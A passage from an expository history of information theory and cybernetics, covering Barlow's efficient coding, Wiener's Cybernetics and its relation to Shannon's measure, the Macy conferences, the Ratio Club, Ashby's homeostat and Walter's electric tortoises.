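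Attneave concluded that the information in a picture is concentrated at edges, and most of all at corners and sharp curves. He supported this with an experiment in which 80 people represented each of 16 outlines with ten dots, and put most of the dots where the outline curved sharply. He also drew a sleeping cat by joining 38 points of greatest curvature with straight lines, and the cat is easy to recognise.

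The psychologists Norman, Phillips and Ross (2001), in *Information concentration along the boundary contours of naturally shaped solid objects*, note that Attneave never published the full results of the dot experiment. Feldman and Singh, in *Information along contours and object boundaries*, gave Attneave's claim a firmer basis by deriving it mathematically from Shannon's definition of information. They added that, on a closed outline, inward curves carry more information than outward ones.

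Attneave proposed that a major function of perception is to describe the world economically by removing some of its redundancy. He recognised that perception also loses information. He filled a square of 19,600 cells with black and white at random. Describing the pattern exactly takes 19,600 bits, but viewers saw only an even texture, and any other random pattern of the same grain would have looked much the same.

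Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, gave the proposal a physiological form. He offered three hypotheses, which could all be true, about what the relays between the sense organs and the brain are for. They might detect "passwords", stimuli with a special meaning for the animal, and he thought this fitted the frog's eye strikingly well. They might act as filters that other parts of the nervous system adjust. Or they might recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. He compared this recoding to a newspaper, which does not report that the sun set yesterday because readers can assume it did.

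To make the third hypothesis precise, Barlow assumed, as McCulloch and Pitts had, that an impulse either occurs or does not in each fixed interval of time. He admitted that this was too simple and cited FitzHugh's evidence against it, but thought it safer to begin by assuming that the nervous system is efficient. The relay then uses fewer impulses by representing the most common inputs with the outputs that contain the fewest impulses.

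In his example, two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others, X and Y, leave it. A and B both fire fairly rarely, and B almost never fires without A. Suppose that in 100 moments the inputs occur as follows.

| Input | Times in 100 | Output | Impulses in | Impulses out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 80 | neither fires | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 10 | X alone | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 9 | Y alone | 18 | 9 |
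| B alone | 1 | X and Y | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 29 | 21 |

The relay saves 8 impulses in 29 and loses no information, because each output corresponds to exactly one input. The rarest input now takes more impulses than before, but it seldom occurs. Fibre X fires when A and B differ, so a physiologist who tested it with A alone or with B alone would misunderstand what it signals. Barlow had arrived at a cell that responds to a complicated feature of the stimulus, like those in the frog experiment, by trying to reduce the number of impulses.

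He predicted that cells would respond less to usual stimuli than to unusual ones, that the code would change when the probabilities of the stimuli changed, and that the outputs would often correspond to complex features. But his first and third hypotheses treat information differently, since a password detector discards most of it, while a code that reduces redundancy is meant to preserve it.

Neuroscientists now call the third hypothesis efficient coding, and it remains influential. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) starts from Barlow's papers to explain why only a few brain cells should be active at once, and adds the separate reason that each impulse uses a large share of a cell's energy. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) calls efficient coding the dominant theory of why the retina is the way it is.

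The theory has had successes, but not quite in the form Barlow gave it. He left noise out of his calculations for simplicity. When light is dim and signals are unreliable, some redundancy is worth keeping, because a receiver can combine several similar signals to reduce errors. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) therefore warns against reducing efficient coding to the removal of correlations. When noise is included, the theory predicts that many ganglion cells compare the centre of their receptive field with its surroundings, as they do, and that this comparison changes with the light level.

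Efficient coding does not explain why the retina has so many kinds of cell. According to the calculation in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, removing redundancy requires only two kinds of ganglion cell, one for increases in light and one for decreases, but even the frog has four. The nervous system has to reduce visual information by a factor of about 100 million, so the retina probably begins by discarding what the animal will not use. The paper suggests treating this as selective computation that loses information, which is closer to Barlow's passwords than to efficient coding.

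Redundancy can also increase further along the visual pathway. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) cites a 2026 *Science* paper titled *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*. Barlow did not claim that every stage of the brain removes redundancy, so such an increase does not count against his theory. He expected the reduction to stop at some point, after which the nervous system has to distribute its picture of the world to all the parts that need it, as a newspaper prints many copies of an edited story.

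## Wiener's book Cybernetics and the Macy conferences

By 1947 Wiener believed that his theory of prediction, his muscle experiments with Rosenblueth, and McCulloch and Pitts's logic of nerve nets belonged to a single science that had no name. That spring, on a visit to France, he met Freymann of the Paris publisher Hermann, who asked him to write a book. Monoskop's *Information theory* repeats a story that MIT's press, which had Wiener under contract, tried to stop the French publication until Freymann negotiated a compromise. *Cybernetics: or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* came out in 1948. Its mathematics was difficult, and Wiener later admitted that the first edition had many misprints, but according to Kline's *What Is Information Theory a Theory Of?* (2004), the book's bold claims fascinated scientists, journalists and the general public.

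Wiener formed the name "cybernetics" from the Greek word for a steersman. The English word "governor" descends from the same Greek word through Latin, and he wanted to honour the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose 1868 article on governors he considered the first significant paper on feedback. The American Society for Cybernetics notes that writers had used the name more than a century earlier for the regulation of societies.

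### Control and communication as one subject

Wiener's main claim was that control and communication are one subject, in machines and in living tissue, because both depend on messages. On a steamship, for example, the position of the steersman's wheel is a message to the steering engine, and steam supplies the force that turns the rudder. The position of the tiller goes back to the engine as a second message, which shuts off the steam when the rudder has turned far enough. To predict whether the rudder will follow the wheel or swing wildly, an engineer has to study how quickly and accurately these messages travel.

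Wiener saw the same kind of loop in a person reaching for a pencil. He wrote that some of the nervous system's most typical activities are circular processes that go out through the muscles and return through the senses.

Wiener held that a message carries information only if it could have been different, and concluded that communication engineering is a branch of statistics.

In the book, Wiener dated his group's awareness of this unity to about 1943. The historian Mai Sugimoto (杉本) describes a more gradual change in a study of how Wiener's idea of cybernetics developed, *ウィーナーの「サイバネティクス」構想の変遷*. According to Sugimoto, Wiener stressed negative feedback in 1943, turned to control mechanisms in 1944 under von Neumann's influence, and proposed communication as the common subject only in 1945.

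The engineers' equations had given a fair estimate of how fast a cat's muscle oscillates, so the same mathematics did apply to organisms and machines. But two systems can follow the same equation for different reasons, as a pendulum and an electrical circuit do. A physiologist could use a general theory of messages to decide what to look for in a nerve, but not to predict what the nerve would do.

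### Nerve cells, memory and the computer

In 1940 Wiener sent Vannevar Bush a memorandum on computing machines. He recommended that they use digits instead of measured quantities, electronic tubes instead of gears, and binary instead of decimal numbers. He also recommended that they run without human help once they had their data, and that they have a memory they could write, read and erase quickly. Bush gave the plan low priority. Wiener did not claim to be the only source of these ideas, which other designers soon put into practice.

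When Pitts joined Wiener's group in 1943, he knew a great deal about logic and nerves but little about electronics. Wiener showed him vacuum tubes and explained that engineers could use them to build his nerve nets. From then on, Wiener regarded the fast computer as an almost ideal model of the problems of the nervous system. A neuron fires or does not fire, which he called precisely analogous to the choice of one binary digit. A synapse determines whether a combination of incoming impulses will make the next cell fire, much as a computer's circuits work out new digits from old ones. Wiener admitted that this account was perhaps too simple, because some synapses might count for more than others and chemical influences might slowly change how a cell responds.

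Wiener made a similar comparison for memory. A computer needs a short-term memory for the intermediate results of a calculation, and one way to build it is to send pulses round a closed circuit. Each trip blurs the pulses a little, so a relay must replace each worn pulse with a fresh one. In a machine at the University of Manchester, a device of this kind kept thousands of yes-or-no decisions for several hours, which required about 360,000 cycles an hour without a mistake. A nerve renews its signal in the same way, because each cell that fires produces a full-sized impulse. He thought it likely that impulses circulating in the brain hold what a person has just experienced.

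He suggested that experience forms long-term memories by permanently changing how easily impulses cross the synapses, which is now the standard view. He also guessed that learning mostly raises the thresholds of cells, an idea that is no longer accepted. It implied that people gradually use up their capacity to learn, which Wiener offered as a possible cause of some of the decline in old age. Experimenters have since found that synapses grow stronger as well as weaker with use, and that new ones form in adults.

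Wiener noted that an operator can clear a computer between problems, but a brain never clears its records. He therefore compared a person's life to a single run of a computer, not to the machine itself.

He also sketched how a brain or a machine could learn from reward. He imagined a mechanism that adds up how well things are going on a scale from pain to pleasure. When the total rises, the mechanism sends a signal everywhere that makes every process active at that moment easier to repeat. When the total falls, the processes active then become harder to repeat. Because the signal doesn't have to reach a specific target, Wiener suggested that hormones could carry it, like the strong-smelling gas that a mine's managers release into the air supply to tell everyone to leave. He insisted that this was only a possible account of learning. Neuroscientists now think that the chemical dopamine carries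 a broadcast signal of roughly this kind.

### Maxwell's demon

The book's most ambitious comparison starts from a puzzle about heat. Maxwell imagined a box of gas divided by a wall, with a tiny gatekeeper at a hole in it. Gas molecules move at different speeds, and the gas is hotter when they move faster on average. The gatekeeper, later known as Maxwell's demon, lets only fast molecules pass from left to right and only slow ones from right to left. The right side grows hot and the left side cold without any work being done on the gas. An engine could run on the temperature difference, and the demon could then sort the molecules again. This would break the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy, or disorder, of an isolated system does not decrease.

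Wiener thought that declaring Maxwell's demon impossible would waste a chance to learn something. The demon has to know how fast each molecule is moving, so it must receive information. Light or something else physical has to carry that information, and by quantum mechanics nobody can observe a molecule with light without disturbing it. The demon and the gas therefore form one system, and the second law of thermodynamics applies to the whole. In time the molecules and the light jostle the demon until it moves as randomly as the gas. Wiener wrote that it falls into "a certain vertigo", a phrase he took from the philosopher Leibniz, and stops sorting.

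Before that happens, the demon may work for a long time. Wiener suggested that enzymes, the molecules that speed up chemical reactions in living things, might be such temporary demons, and that organisms, including people, could be seen the same way. An enzyme eventually stops working, and, in Wiener's words, "the stable state of a living organism is to be dead". In this picture, an organism uses information to hold off disorder until it dies.

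Physicists now explain the demon somewhat differently. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of memory must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Charles Bennett later showed that the demon could in principle measure molecules without releasing this heat, but would eventually have to erase its records to make room for new ones. Wiener was right to count the demon as part of the system, but he attributed its limits to measurement rather than erasure.

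The comparison with enzymes is weaker because an enzyme speeds up a reaction in both directions and, as Wiener noted, does not change the final equilibrium. Enzymes can therefore sort molecules against their natural tendency only if something supplies energy, as the cell does for the proteins that pump sodium out of a nerve. An organism likewise keeps its order by eating and giving off heat, and although information directs this process, it cannot replace the food.

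The book's best-known sentence is "Information is information, not matter or energy." Wiener wrote it after comparing the brain with the computers of his day, whose tubes used kilowatts of power. The energy used in a single operation was tiny and did not measure what the machine had achieved. He was rejecting earlier materialists' claim that the brain secretes thought as the liver secretes bile. The same message can travel as current in a wire or impulses in a nerve, so the amount of information does not depend on the material. By Wiener's account of Maxwell's demon, though, every message needs some physical carrier.

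### Wiener's measure and Shannon's

In *Cybernetics* (1948), Wiener defined information as the opposite of entropy. The amount of information in a system, he wrote, measures how organised it is, and its entropy measures how disorganised it is. Shannon, in the same year, used entropy itself as the measure of the information a source produces. The difference between the two definitions is small, although they seem to contradict each other.

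Suppose a sender chooses one of eight equally likely messages. Wiener's quantity is Shannon's entropy with a minus sign. (Wiener wrote his formula for continuous quantities, such as the reading of a dial.)

| What the receiver knows | Shannon's entropy, bits | Wiener's information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| It could be any of the eight | 3 | −3 |
| It is one of two | 1 | −1 |
| It is one particular message | 0 | 0 |

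A noisy message that narrows the eight possibilities to two reduces Shannon's uncertainty from 3 bits to 1 and raises Wiener's information from −3 bits to −1. The receiver gains 2 bits by either measure.

Their results for noise also agree. Wiener asked how much a receiver learns about a varying quantity from a reading that includes random error, when both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The answer is half the logarithm of the total variance divided by the variance of the noise. If the message has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, each reading gives

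½ × log₂((4 + 1) / 1) = 1.16 bits.

If the noise is as strong as the message, each reading gives only half a bit. Shannon's formula for the capacity of a telephone line with random noise gives the same amount per reading.

Wiener concluded from his definition that nothing a person or machine does to a message can, on average, increase the information in it, just as nothing that happens in an isolated system can reduce its entropy. McCulloch wrote in *Why the Mind Is in the Head* that this rule limits people's knowledge, conversation and even inventive thought.

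In a 1948 letter quoted by Kline, Shannon told Wiener that he did not think the difference in sign between their measures of information had "any real significance". Shannon was considering how much information a choice produces, which is more when there are more possibilities to choose from, while Wiener was considering how much somebody knows about a situation, which is less when there are more possibilities. Wiener agreed, but the physicist Léon Brillouin, who coined the word "negentropy" for negative entropy, objected to Wiener's change of sign in 1951.

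The difference between Wiener's and Shannon's viewpoints mattered more once they wrote in ordinary language. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular account of cybernetics, Wiener wrote that a haphazard sequence of symbols can convey no information. For Shannon, a source that picks its symbols completely at random produces the most information possible, about 4.75 bits per symbol for the 27-symbol alphabet in his experiments with English. Wiener was thinking of the order in a pattern, and Shannon of the number of messages the sender might have sent.

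### Who deserved the credit

Wiener wrote that the idea of measuring information statistically had occurred at about the same time to Shannon, to the British statistician R. A. Fisher and to himself. Fisher's purpose was statistical estimation, Shannon's was coding, and Wiener's was separating messages from noise. Wiener also credited a personal communication from von Neumann with helping him reach his formula. Weaver (1949) reported in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* that von Neumann had traced the link between entropy and "missing information" back to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann in 1894.

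Shannon also acknowledged a debt to Wiener, writing in 1948 that Wiener's wartime report contained "the first clear-cut formulation of communication theory as a statistical problem". In the 1950s scientists spoke of both the "Shannon-Wiener" and the "Wiener-Shannon" concept of information, and Wiener insisted that the theory belonged equally to both men. Later writers mostly dropped Wiener's name. In *The Historiographic Conception of Information*, Geoghegan (2008) quotes a history that dates the theory's sudden arrival to July 1948, as well as a press release on Shannon's death that called him its father.

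Wiener has a good claim to the statistical approach and an equal claim to the measure of information, but he had no counterpart to Shannon's theorem for noisy channels. Engineers built information theory on that theorem, so the field is reasonably associated with Shannon. Kline describes how electrical engineers had separated the two men's work by the 1960s, calling Wiener's "statistical communication theory".

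### The Macy meetings

The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953 where scientists debated these ideas. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics "Thought Collective"*, all but one took place in New York. The conferences grew out of a smaller meeting that the foundation had sponsored in 1942, where Rosenblueth presented the theory of purpose that he, Wiener and Bigelow published the following year. McCulloch and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson were in the audience. In the winter of 1943 to 1944, Wiener and von Neumann also brought engineers, physiologists and mathematicians together at Princeton.

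McCulloch chaired all ten conferences, and Frank Fremont-Smith organised them for the foundation. The group began with 21 regular members. Besides Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch, Pitts, Rosenblueth and Bigelow, they included Mead, Bateson, the psychologist Kurt Lewin, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie and the philosopher F. S. C. Northrop. At each conference, the members and a few invited guests spent two days in informal talks, discussion and shared meals.

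The first meeting opened on 8 March 1946 with talks by von Neumann on computers and the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó on nerves. Wiener then spoke about machines that regulate themselves, and Rosenblueth about purposeful behaviour. The group called its subject "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems" and changed the title twice in the next year and a half. In 1949 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist newly arrived from Vienna whom the group had asked to edit its proceedings, found the title too difficult for his limited English. He proposed using the title of Wiener's book, *Cybernetics*, instead. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, the members agreed enthusiastically and Wiener left the room to hide his tears.

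The discussions were often quarrelsome. The biophysicist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had hoped to recruit, came once, in 1948, and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". In 1953 McCulloch wrote in *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* that the members' most notable agreement was that they had learned to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

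McCulloch also explained that as chairman he had deliberately given the floor to whoever disagreed, so people who understood and agreed do not appear in the record. The published proceedings therefore probably make the group look more divided than it was. They cover only the last five meetings, and historians have to rely on summaries, letters and recollections for the first five.

### Whether the nervous system is digital

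McCulloch's 1953 summary describes how the group compared analogue and digital computers. An analogue device makes small errors, but its accuracy depends on how well it is made. A digital device can make a large mistake, but it does not need precise parts, and each extra decimal place is no harder to add than the one before. Reading a slide rule to one more decimal place requires a scale ten times as fine, whereas an abacus needs only one more row of beads.

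McCulloch thought that the nervous system was digital, and called it "par excellence a logical machine". Ralph Gerard, a physiologist from Chicago, disagreed from the first meeting, where he said that the brain works much more by analogue than by digital means. He set out his case at the seventh meeting, in 1950, in a paper titled *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*. Gerard accepted that nerve fibres carry all-or-none impulses, but doubted that this settled how the brain works. Hormones, the brain's own chemistry and electrical changes at the synapses all affect its activity by degrees. He also complained that the members had begun by discussing the brain as if it were a digital machine and had slipped into saying that it was one.

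The group had already fought over a related question. In 1947 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that we perceive whole shapes through continuous electrical fields in the brain. McCulloch and Pitts told him there was no evidence for his theory. McCulloch later added that the brain areas where such a field should spread are not next to one another. The psychologist Molly Harrower was so unhappy with how Köhler was treated that she threatened to resign, and later did. In 1949 von Neumann sent a message arguing that the brain has too few neurons to account for what people can do, so much of the work must happen inside the cells. The physiologists were pleased until Pitts showed that the calculation was wrong.

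Gerard's caution has held up better than McCulloch's claim. A single impulse is all-or-none, but the time between impulses varies continuously, as MacKay and McCulloch himself assumed in a 1952 calculation. The voltages that determine whether a cell fires also vary continuously. McCulloch's side still had a good reason for its preference, because the logic of nerve nets let researchers work out exactly what a given arrangement would compute, and nobody could yet do that with chemical influences.

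### Whether information can leave out meaning

Shannon came to three of the ten meetings and brought his maze-solving machine to one of them. His measure ignores meaning.

MacKay found this too narrow. At a London symposium in 1950, he had proposed that scientists distinguish several kinds of information, each with its own adjective. Kline explains that MacKay called Shannon and Wiener's quantity "selective" information because it measures the choice of one message from a set. He called information from an experiment "structural" when it concerns how many independent features the experiment can reveal, and "metrical" when it concerns how precisely the experiment reveals them.

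In 1951 MacKay spoke at the eighth Macy meeting. He thought that a theory of communication should also describe what a message does to the person who receives it. He developed the view that people are always ready to act in certain ways if certain things happen, and that the meaning of a message is how it changes that readiness. For example, a driver who hears that a bridge is closed may do nothing right away, but she will now take another road if she sets out.

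Shannon replied that the word "information" was perhaps more trouble than it was worth, though a better one was hard to find. Because he had left meaning out, he could give a line one number, whoever was using it. In MacKay's account the same sentence means different things to the driver and to her neighbour without a car, so measuring its meaning would first require finding out what each listener was prepared to do. MacKay had identified something that Shannon's theory does not describe, but he could not offer a measure as definite as the bit.

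The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel presented another approach at the last meeting, in 1953, which he had worked out with Rudolf Carnap. They measured the information in a sentence by how many possible states of the world it rules out. Suppose it is either raining or not and either cold or not, with all four combinations equally likely. "It is raining and cold" leaves one combination possible and carries 2 bits, while "it is raining or cold" leaves three and carries only about 0.4. The calculation does not depend on the listener, but it works only for a very simple language in which somebody has listed every possible state. It also assigns the most information to a self-contradictory sentence, because such a sentence rules out every state.

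### Whether the ideas apply to societies

Mead and Bateson believed that feedback could help explain how societies hold together or fall apart. In his fieldwork of the 1930s, Bateson had described how boasting by one group provokes more boasting by its rivals, and he could use the idea of feedback to ask what keeps such a contest from growing without limit. According to McCulloch's summary, the anthropologists reported that isolated communities stay stable through elaborate systems of praise, blame, hazing, forms of address and rules about kinship and eating. Other members applied the same ideas to markets, fights between roosters and arms races. In September 1946 Bateson organised a separate meeting for social scientists, which the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton attended.

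At first Wiener shared some of this confidence. The American Society for Cybernetics records that he and von Neumann told the first meeting that their theories would be useful in economics and political science. But when Mead and Bateson urged him to devote much of his energy to social problems, Wiener refused and explained why in the book.

His first reason was that the statistics cover too short a time. Prediction from a time series requires a long record made under constant conditions. Adding steel figures from before the Bessemer process lengthens the record but does little to help predict the industry afterwards, and the same is true of rubber figures from before the spread of the motor car. More test flights could have supplied the records that his wartime predictor lacked, but economists cannot repeat history under constant conditions.

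His second reason was that social scientists alter what they study. An astronomer's observations have no effect on the stars, but "an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset the stock market". Wiener doubted that any community was quite the same after an anthropologist had visited it. He concluded that part of the subject would have to be left to historians, who tell what happened without trying to calculate it.

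Wiener still used the terms of cybernetics to describe society. He thought that small communities have real homeostasis, because a person who habitually cheats the neighbours will feel their disapproval and may have to leave, but that large societies have little, because rich people can escape public opinion and own the newspapers and radio stations. He rejected the belief that free competition keeps an economy stable. Using the theory of games that von Neumann had developed with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, he argued that when there are many players, they keep forming and betraying alliances and never reach a stable arrangement.

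Wiener even proposed a measure of a group's independence, which compares the number of decisions that enter the group from outside with the number its members make, but he did not apply it to any real group. So his objection was mainly to the hope that cybernetics could predict or cure social troubles, and it does not apply to the looser claim that praise and blame can work as feedback. That claim is also hard to test, because somebody can usually find one feedback loop that explains why a community has stayed the same and another that explains why it has changed.

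The psychiatrists and psychologists wanted a common measure for human desires, like economists' prices and utilities. McCulloch raised a difficulty by describing a net of only six neurons that would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale of value could describe the preferences of a creature with such a nervous system, since A would have to rank both above and below C.

### The historians' accounts

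The fullest history of the meetings is *The Cybernetics Group* (1991) by the physicist and historian Steve Heims, who presented the members as founders of postwar American social science. In *The Mechanization of the Mind*, the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy treated them as forerunners of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. In *The Macy Conferences*, Whitaker (2003) thinks each writer selected the facts that suited his interest, though both admitted it.

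Whitaker argues that the main ideas of cybernetics were already present at the 1942 meeting and that the later conferences mostly spread them, contrary to the common story that the conferences created the field. Most of the members were psychologists or specialists in the nervous system, no economist or political scientist ever took part, and Wiener and von Neumann missed the last three meetings. The participants remained in their original disciplines.

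He goes too far when he adds that the meetings contributed almost nothing beyond the name. McCulloch recalled that by 1948 the members had decided that the energy returned in a feedback loop matters less than the information it carries about the result of an action. As a result, their discussions moved from feedback towards coding, language and memory. That is a considerable change from the theory of 1942, which had no measure of information.

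The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles took a darker view of the meetings in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). According to Steen's outline of her chapter on the subject, Hayles argues that the participants came to see people and machines as "brothers under the skin" and to rank information above the matter that carries it. Theory, models of the nerves and working machines each helped this view to prevail. The anthropologist Samuel Gerald Collins summarises the result that Hayles regrets as a world in which even a person's inner life becomes a flow of information that others can sell and manipulate, and he warns against thinking that this was inevitable.

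Taken alone, Wiener's sentence about matter and energy supports Hayles. His discussion of Maxwell's demon does not, because there the physical carrier of the information eventually stops the demon from sorting. Some members also resisted the view she describes. Gerard appealed to the brain's chemistry and MacKay paid attention to the listener, and Hayles herself treats MacKay's theory as an alternative that lost.

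Kline offers a less dramatic explanation of why it lost. He finds that scientists never agreed on what information is and instead divided the subject among their fields. Fisher's measure stayed in statistics, Shannon's became the "information theory" of American engineers, and British physicists went on using the same phrase for the study of scientific method.

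## Machines that imitated animals: the homeostat, the tortoises and the maze-solving mouse

Shannon demonstrated a maze-solving machine at the eighth Macy meeting, in 1951, and the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby demonstrated one that restored its own balance at the ninth, in 1952. W. Grey Walter, a physiologist in Bristol who studied the brain's electrical rhythms, had also built a pair of electric tortoises that found their way around his house. Ashby and Walter wanted to explain living brains, while Shannon's machine came out of his work on switching circuits.

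### The Ratio Club

In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital in London, wrote to Walter proposing a dining club for people "who had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". The club first met on 14 September, with McCulloch as speaker. *The Ratio Club* (Husbands and Holland, 2008) lists 21 members, among them Ashby, Walter, MacKay, Barlow and Turing. Bates barred professors so that junior people could argue freely. It met in a hospital basement, after a meal and beer, until 1955, and once more in 1958. Pitts and Shannon both came as guests.

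Unlike the Macy group, the club had no social scientists, and most of its members studied the brain. Many had worked on radar or gunnery during the war, and biologists among them had come to think of a radar set as a kind of artificial sense organ.

They also admired Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) Craik proposed that the brain builds small-scale models of the world and uses them to try out actions before taking them, and that a machine could in principle do the same. He died in a traffic accident at 31, on the last day of the war in Europe. Bates wrote "No Craik" in his notes for the first meeting and underlined it three times. Walter traced the idea for his tortoises to a wartime talk with Craik about goal-seeking missiles. In 1947 he wrote that Wiener's group thought along the same lines as Craik, "but with much less sparkle and humour".

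### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby wanted to know how an animal comes to behave in ways that keep it alive. His standard example was a kitten that at first behaves chaotically near a fire and later learns to deal with it. An animal has far too few genes to specify every connection in its brain, so he looked for a simple rule by which the connections could organize themselves.

A thermostat wired backwards turns the heater on when the room is too hot, which makes the room even hotter. Ordinary feedback cannot correct this, because the feedback itself is wrong. Ashby's solution was to add a second, slower loop that changes the system's own connections whenever an important quantity leaves its safe limits, and keeps changing them until the quantity stays within those limits. He called such a system ultrastable.

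Ashby demonstrated the principle with the homeostat, whose first successful test the University of Illinois Archives date to March 1948. His *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes four boxes, each with a magnet that turns on a pivot. A wire attached to each magnet dips into a trough of water with a voltage across it, and picks up a voltage that depends on where the magnet points. A vacuum tube in each box converts this into a current that flows to the other three boxes and pushes their magnets. Depending on how the direction and strength of these pushes are set, the magnets either return to the centre after a nudge or swing away as each push leads to a larger one.

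Each box also had a rotary switch with 25 positions, which Ashby had wired with values from a printed table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed, and the switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

Ashby began with a single box that fed back into itself. He reversed a connection by hand, the magnet swung out of bounds, and the first new setting brought it back. After a second reversal, three settings failed and the fourth worked. He also tried complications he had not thought of when he built the machine. He joined two magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, and the machine found stable settings. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again.

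Ashby could train the homeostat. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second did not move the opposite way, he "punished" the machine by forcing the third past its limit. Two punishments were enough to produce the response he wanted.

Ashby contrasted the homeostat with an autopilot, which keeps an aeroplane level. If a mechanic connects the autopilot to the wing flaps in reverse, it makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. An ultrastable autopilot would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its connections until the plane levelled.

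The homeostat's behaviour looks spontaneous to anyone who sees only its magnets, which suddenly begin to respond in a new way for no visible reason. Someone who can also see the switches could predict every change. Ashby thought this might reconcile people who regard animals as strictly determined with people who credit them with spontaneity, because the two groups are describing different sets of variables.

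### Why adaptation must go part by part

Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Trying each of them for two and a half seconds would take about eleven days. The search is usually much shorter, because it ends at the first stable combination. If one in ten combinations is stable, the machine needs ten trials on average, or 25 seconds, however many combinations there are.

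Finding a setting takes much longer when it has to suit many environments at once. Suppose that a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that finding one that does takes a second. The chance that a setting suits three environments is then one in a thousand, and finding one takes 100 seconds. Ashby calculated that for twenty environments the search would take 3.2 billion centuries.

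He then compared three ways a system of 1,000 variables could settle down if each variable had an even chance of becoming stable in any second.

| How the variables settle | Average time |
|---|---|
| All must be stable in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another, each keeping its place once stable | 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes |
| All at the same time, but independently | About 11 seconds |

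Ashby's printed figures for the last two cases, 8 minutes and half a second, do not follow from his formulas, but the errors do not affect his conclusion. A brain with ten billion nerve cells cannot be one large homeostat that depends on finding a stable setting by chance. It has to adapt in parts, keeping the settings that work in each part while the others go on searching.

Ashby also addressed two ways in which the homeostat was unlike an animal. It was either adapted or not, whereas a puppy becomes steadier on its legs day by day. It also usually lost its adaptation to one environment when it adapted to a second, whereas a child who learns two times three does not forget two times two. A system made of separate parts improves gradually and keeps earlier gains. He cited an experiment in which a sea anemone was given both meat and paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth. After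 eight or ten trials that side had learned to reject the paper, but the other side still accepted it.

Completely separate parts, however, cannot deal with a world in which one thing affects another. Ashby wanted a system whose parts are independent at some times and connected at others. He admitted that the properties of such systems were subtle. In 1956 he noted in *Volume 20 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that he had a better proof that learning parts must be separated.

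Ashby made large claims for the homeostat in public. Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported that he considered it the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain, and that it "really thinks", meaning that it acts on its own when its situation changes. Others were less impressed. At the Macy meeting, Bigelow asked how finding an equilibrium at random resembled learning. Walter compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when somebody disturbs it, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep. More recently, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the admiring notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, objected to Ashby's later claim that every isolated system of fixed laws moves towards equilibrium, since some chaotic systems wander indefinitely.

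Bigelow's question was fair, because the homeostat does not use the result of one trial to choose the next, so its hundredth search is no quicker than its first. But it does adapt, without anyone identifying the wrong connection for it.

### Walter's tortoises

Walter thought he could never build a model brain with as many parts as a real one, and wondered whether the richness of the connections mattered more than the number of cells. He imagined a creature with only two nerve cells, A and B, which could behave in seven ways: neither cell active, only A active, only B active, both active independently, A driving B, B driving A, or each driving the other. With 1,000 cells there are 999,000 possible one-way links, and so about 10³⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of connection.

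To test the idea he built two machines at home with his wife Vivian, also a brain researcher, and showed them to the press in December 1949. He called them Elmer and Elsie and named their species *Machina speculatrix* because they explored. *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003) reconstructs how they worked from Walter's unpublished notes. Each tortoise had three wheels. One motor drove the front wheel while another steered it continually in one direction. A light-sensitive cell sat on the steering column, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. The shell hung loosely on a rubber mount, and any push on it closed a switch. Two vacuum tubes, each with a relay, served as the nerve cells.

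| Situation | Driving motor | Steering motor | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light in view | Half speed | Full speed | Advances in loops |
| Moderate light in view | Full speed | Off | Runs almost straight |
| Strong light in view | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |
| Shell touching something | Alternates | Alternates | Butts, turns and recoils |

A moderate light triggered one relay only after both tubes had amplified its signal in turn, while a strong light triggered the other relay after the first tube alone. When its steering stopped, the tortoise was rarely pointing straight at the light, so it drifted off course, lost the light, began turning again and picked it up at a better angle. Its errors shrank as it approached.

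A push on the shell connected the output of the second tube to the input of the first, and the amplifier began to oscillate about once a second. Bell Labs engineers had struggled for years to prevent such oscillation in their telephone amplifiers, where they called it singing. Walter used it to shake the tortoise free of obstacles. While the oscillation lasted, the circuit could not respond to light, so the tortoise got clear of the chair leg before it headed for the lamp again.

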